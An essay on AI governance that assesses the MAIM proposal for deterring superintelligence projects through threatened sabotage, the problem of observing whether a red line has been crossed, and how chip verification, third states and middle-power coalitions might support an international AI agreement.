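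Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would also fear that the rival might lose control of its system. AI projects depend on data centres, chips and software, all of which an enemy can attack, so a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. If both superpowers reason this way, neither will rush to build superintelligence, even without a treaty or mutual trust. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

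The threatened attacks would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. To make the stand-off safer, the three propose that states explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities and open them to some inspection.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would destroy it in return. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens sabotage before a project succeeds. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but may not know when a rival's AI research has become intolerable.

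Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as a red line. He expects that such a project would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that gives its authors' own views, argues that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a conflict. Progress might also be too fast for rivals to respond once the line was crossed. Developers can't reliably predict their own models' abilities, and a foreign government would know even less.

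Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. The essay calls this argument circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to respond.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy and disconnect machines when they notice an attack. The essay cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of 10,000 AI chips, a 290-day training run would take about 325 days. A five-week delay could help someone trying to negotiate, but it would do little to deter a government that expected to dominate the world.

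To make its threat more frightening, a state would have to threaten more than the AI project itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that destroying data centres would dramatically escalate tensions between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage took place in wartime. A mistake about what a building contained could start a needless war.

Supporters can reply that such a war might happen without any deterrence policy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observes that great powers facing this kind of threat have sometimes started preventive wars. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence raises the risk of escalation but argues that an unrestricted race does too. The comparison is fair, but it favours deterrence only if the threat slows the race. *Against racing to AGI* also expects any such arrangement to be temporary, because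 chips and methods keep improving.

Deterrence also conflicts with good security. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains, AI projects would need enough protection to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but not enough to stop a rival government from watching and sabotaging the projects. A secure-system agreement pushes states towards stronger protection, so the better it worked, the harder sabotage would become.

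MIRI's essay proposes moving the red line to something easier to observe, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would make the threat clearer, but it would also stop some harmless work. It would rely on the same chip records and inspections as a compute cap, so it could serve as a last resort behind an agreement. It is a poor substitute for an agreement, because without agreed inspections a government would have to rely on satellite images and spies' reports to decide whether to attack.

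### States outside the agreement

The breakout formula shows why a deal between only the United States and China might not hold for long. Based on Stanford HAI's count, one-thousandth of the world's AI computing power is about 17,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 170 days. Most states with that many chips lack the staff and methods to use them that efficiently, but they could learn from published research and start from an open-weight model.

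Some third states would be essential from the start. A reliable count of new chips needs records from ASML in the Netherlands, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and TSMC in Taiwan.

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both superpowers could attract nearly every other state. But governments that want more AI of their own may suspect that the agreement is meant to keep the superpowers ahead. Sanctions might force a small state to register its chips, but a state that joined under pressure would have little reason to help find anyone else's undeclared chips.

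Shared computing could be a better incentive. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because a joint institution normally tells its members how it uses what they contribute. They compare this with the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two strategic industries under common rules after the Second World War. Members of an AI agreement could offer a third state guaranteed time at a jointly run data centre if it registered its own chips and admitted inspectors. The state would get computing power it might not be able to afford, and the verifier would have one large site to watch instead of many small ones.

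A state might still refuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Striking a weak state would carry less risk of a major war than striking China or the United States. But the danger of acting on a mistaken report would be the same, and a policy of bombing only weak states would give them a reason to seek powerful protectors.

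Middle powers, which have influence but no frontier developers, could also form their own coalition. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan made supplies of chips and chipmaking equipment conditional on inspections, they could pressure both superpowers. They would have to act together, and most of them depend on the United States for security and on China for trade. Even a united coalition could limit only the supply of new chips, so either superpower could still train models on the millions of chips already in use.

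Such a coalition might be more useful for checking compliance. Its members could host the neutral data centre where the superpowers re-run each other's recorded computations, protect whistleblowers from both countries, and examine satellite images that neither side trusts the other to interpret. They could also publish the locations and sizes of their own large data centres now, so inspectors would have fewer unknown sites to investigate if the United States and China later reached a deal.
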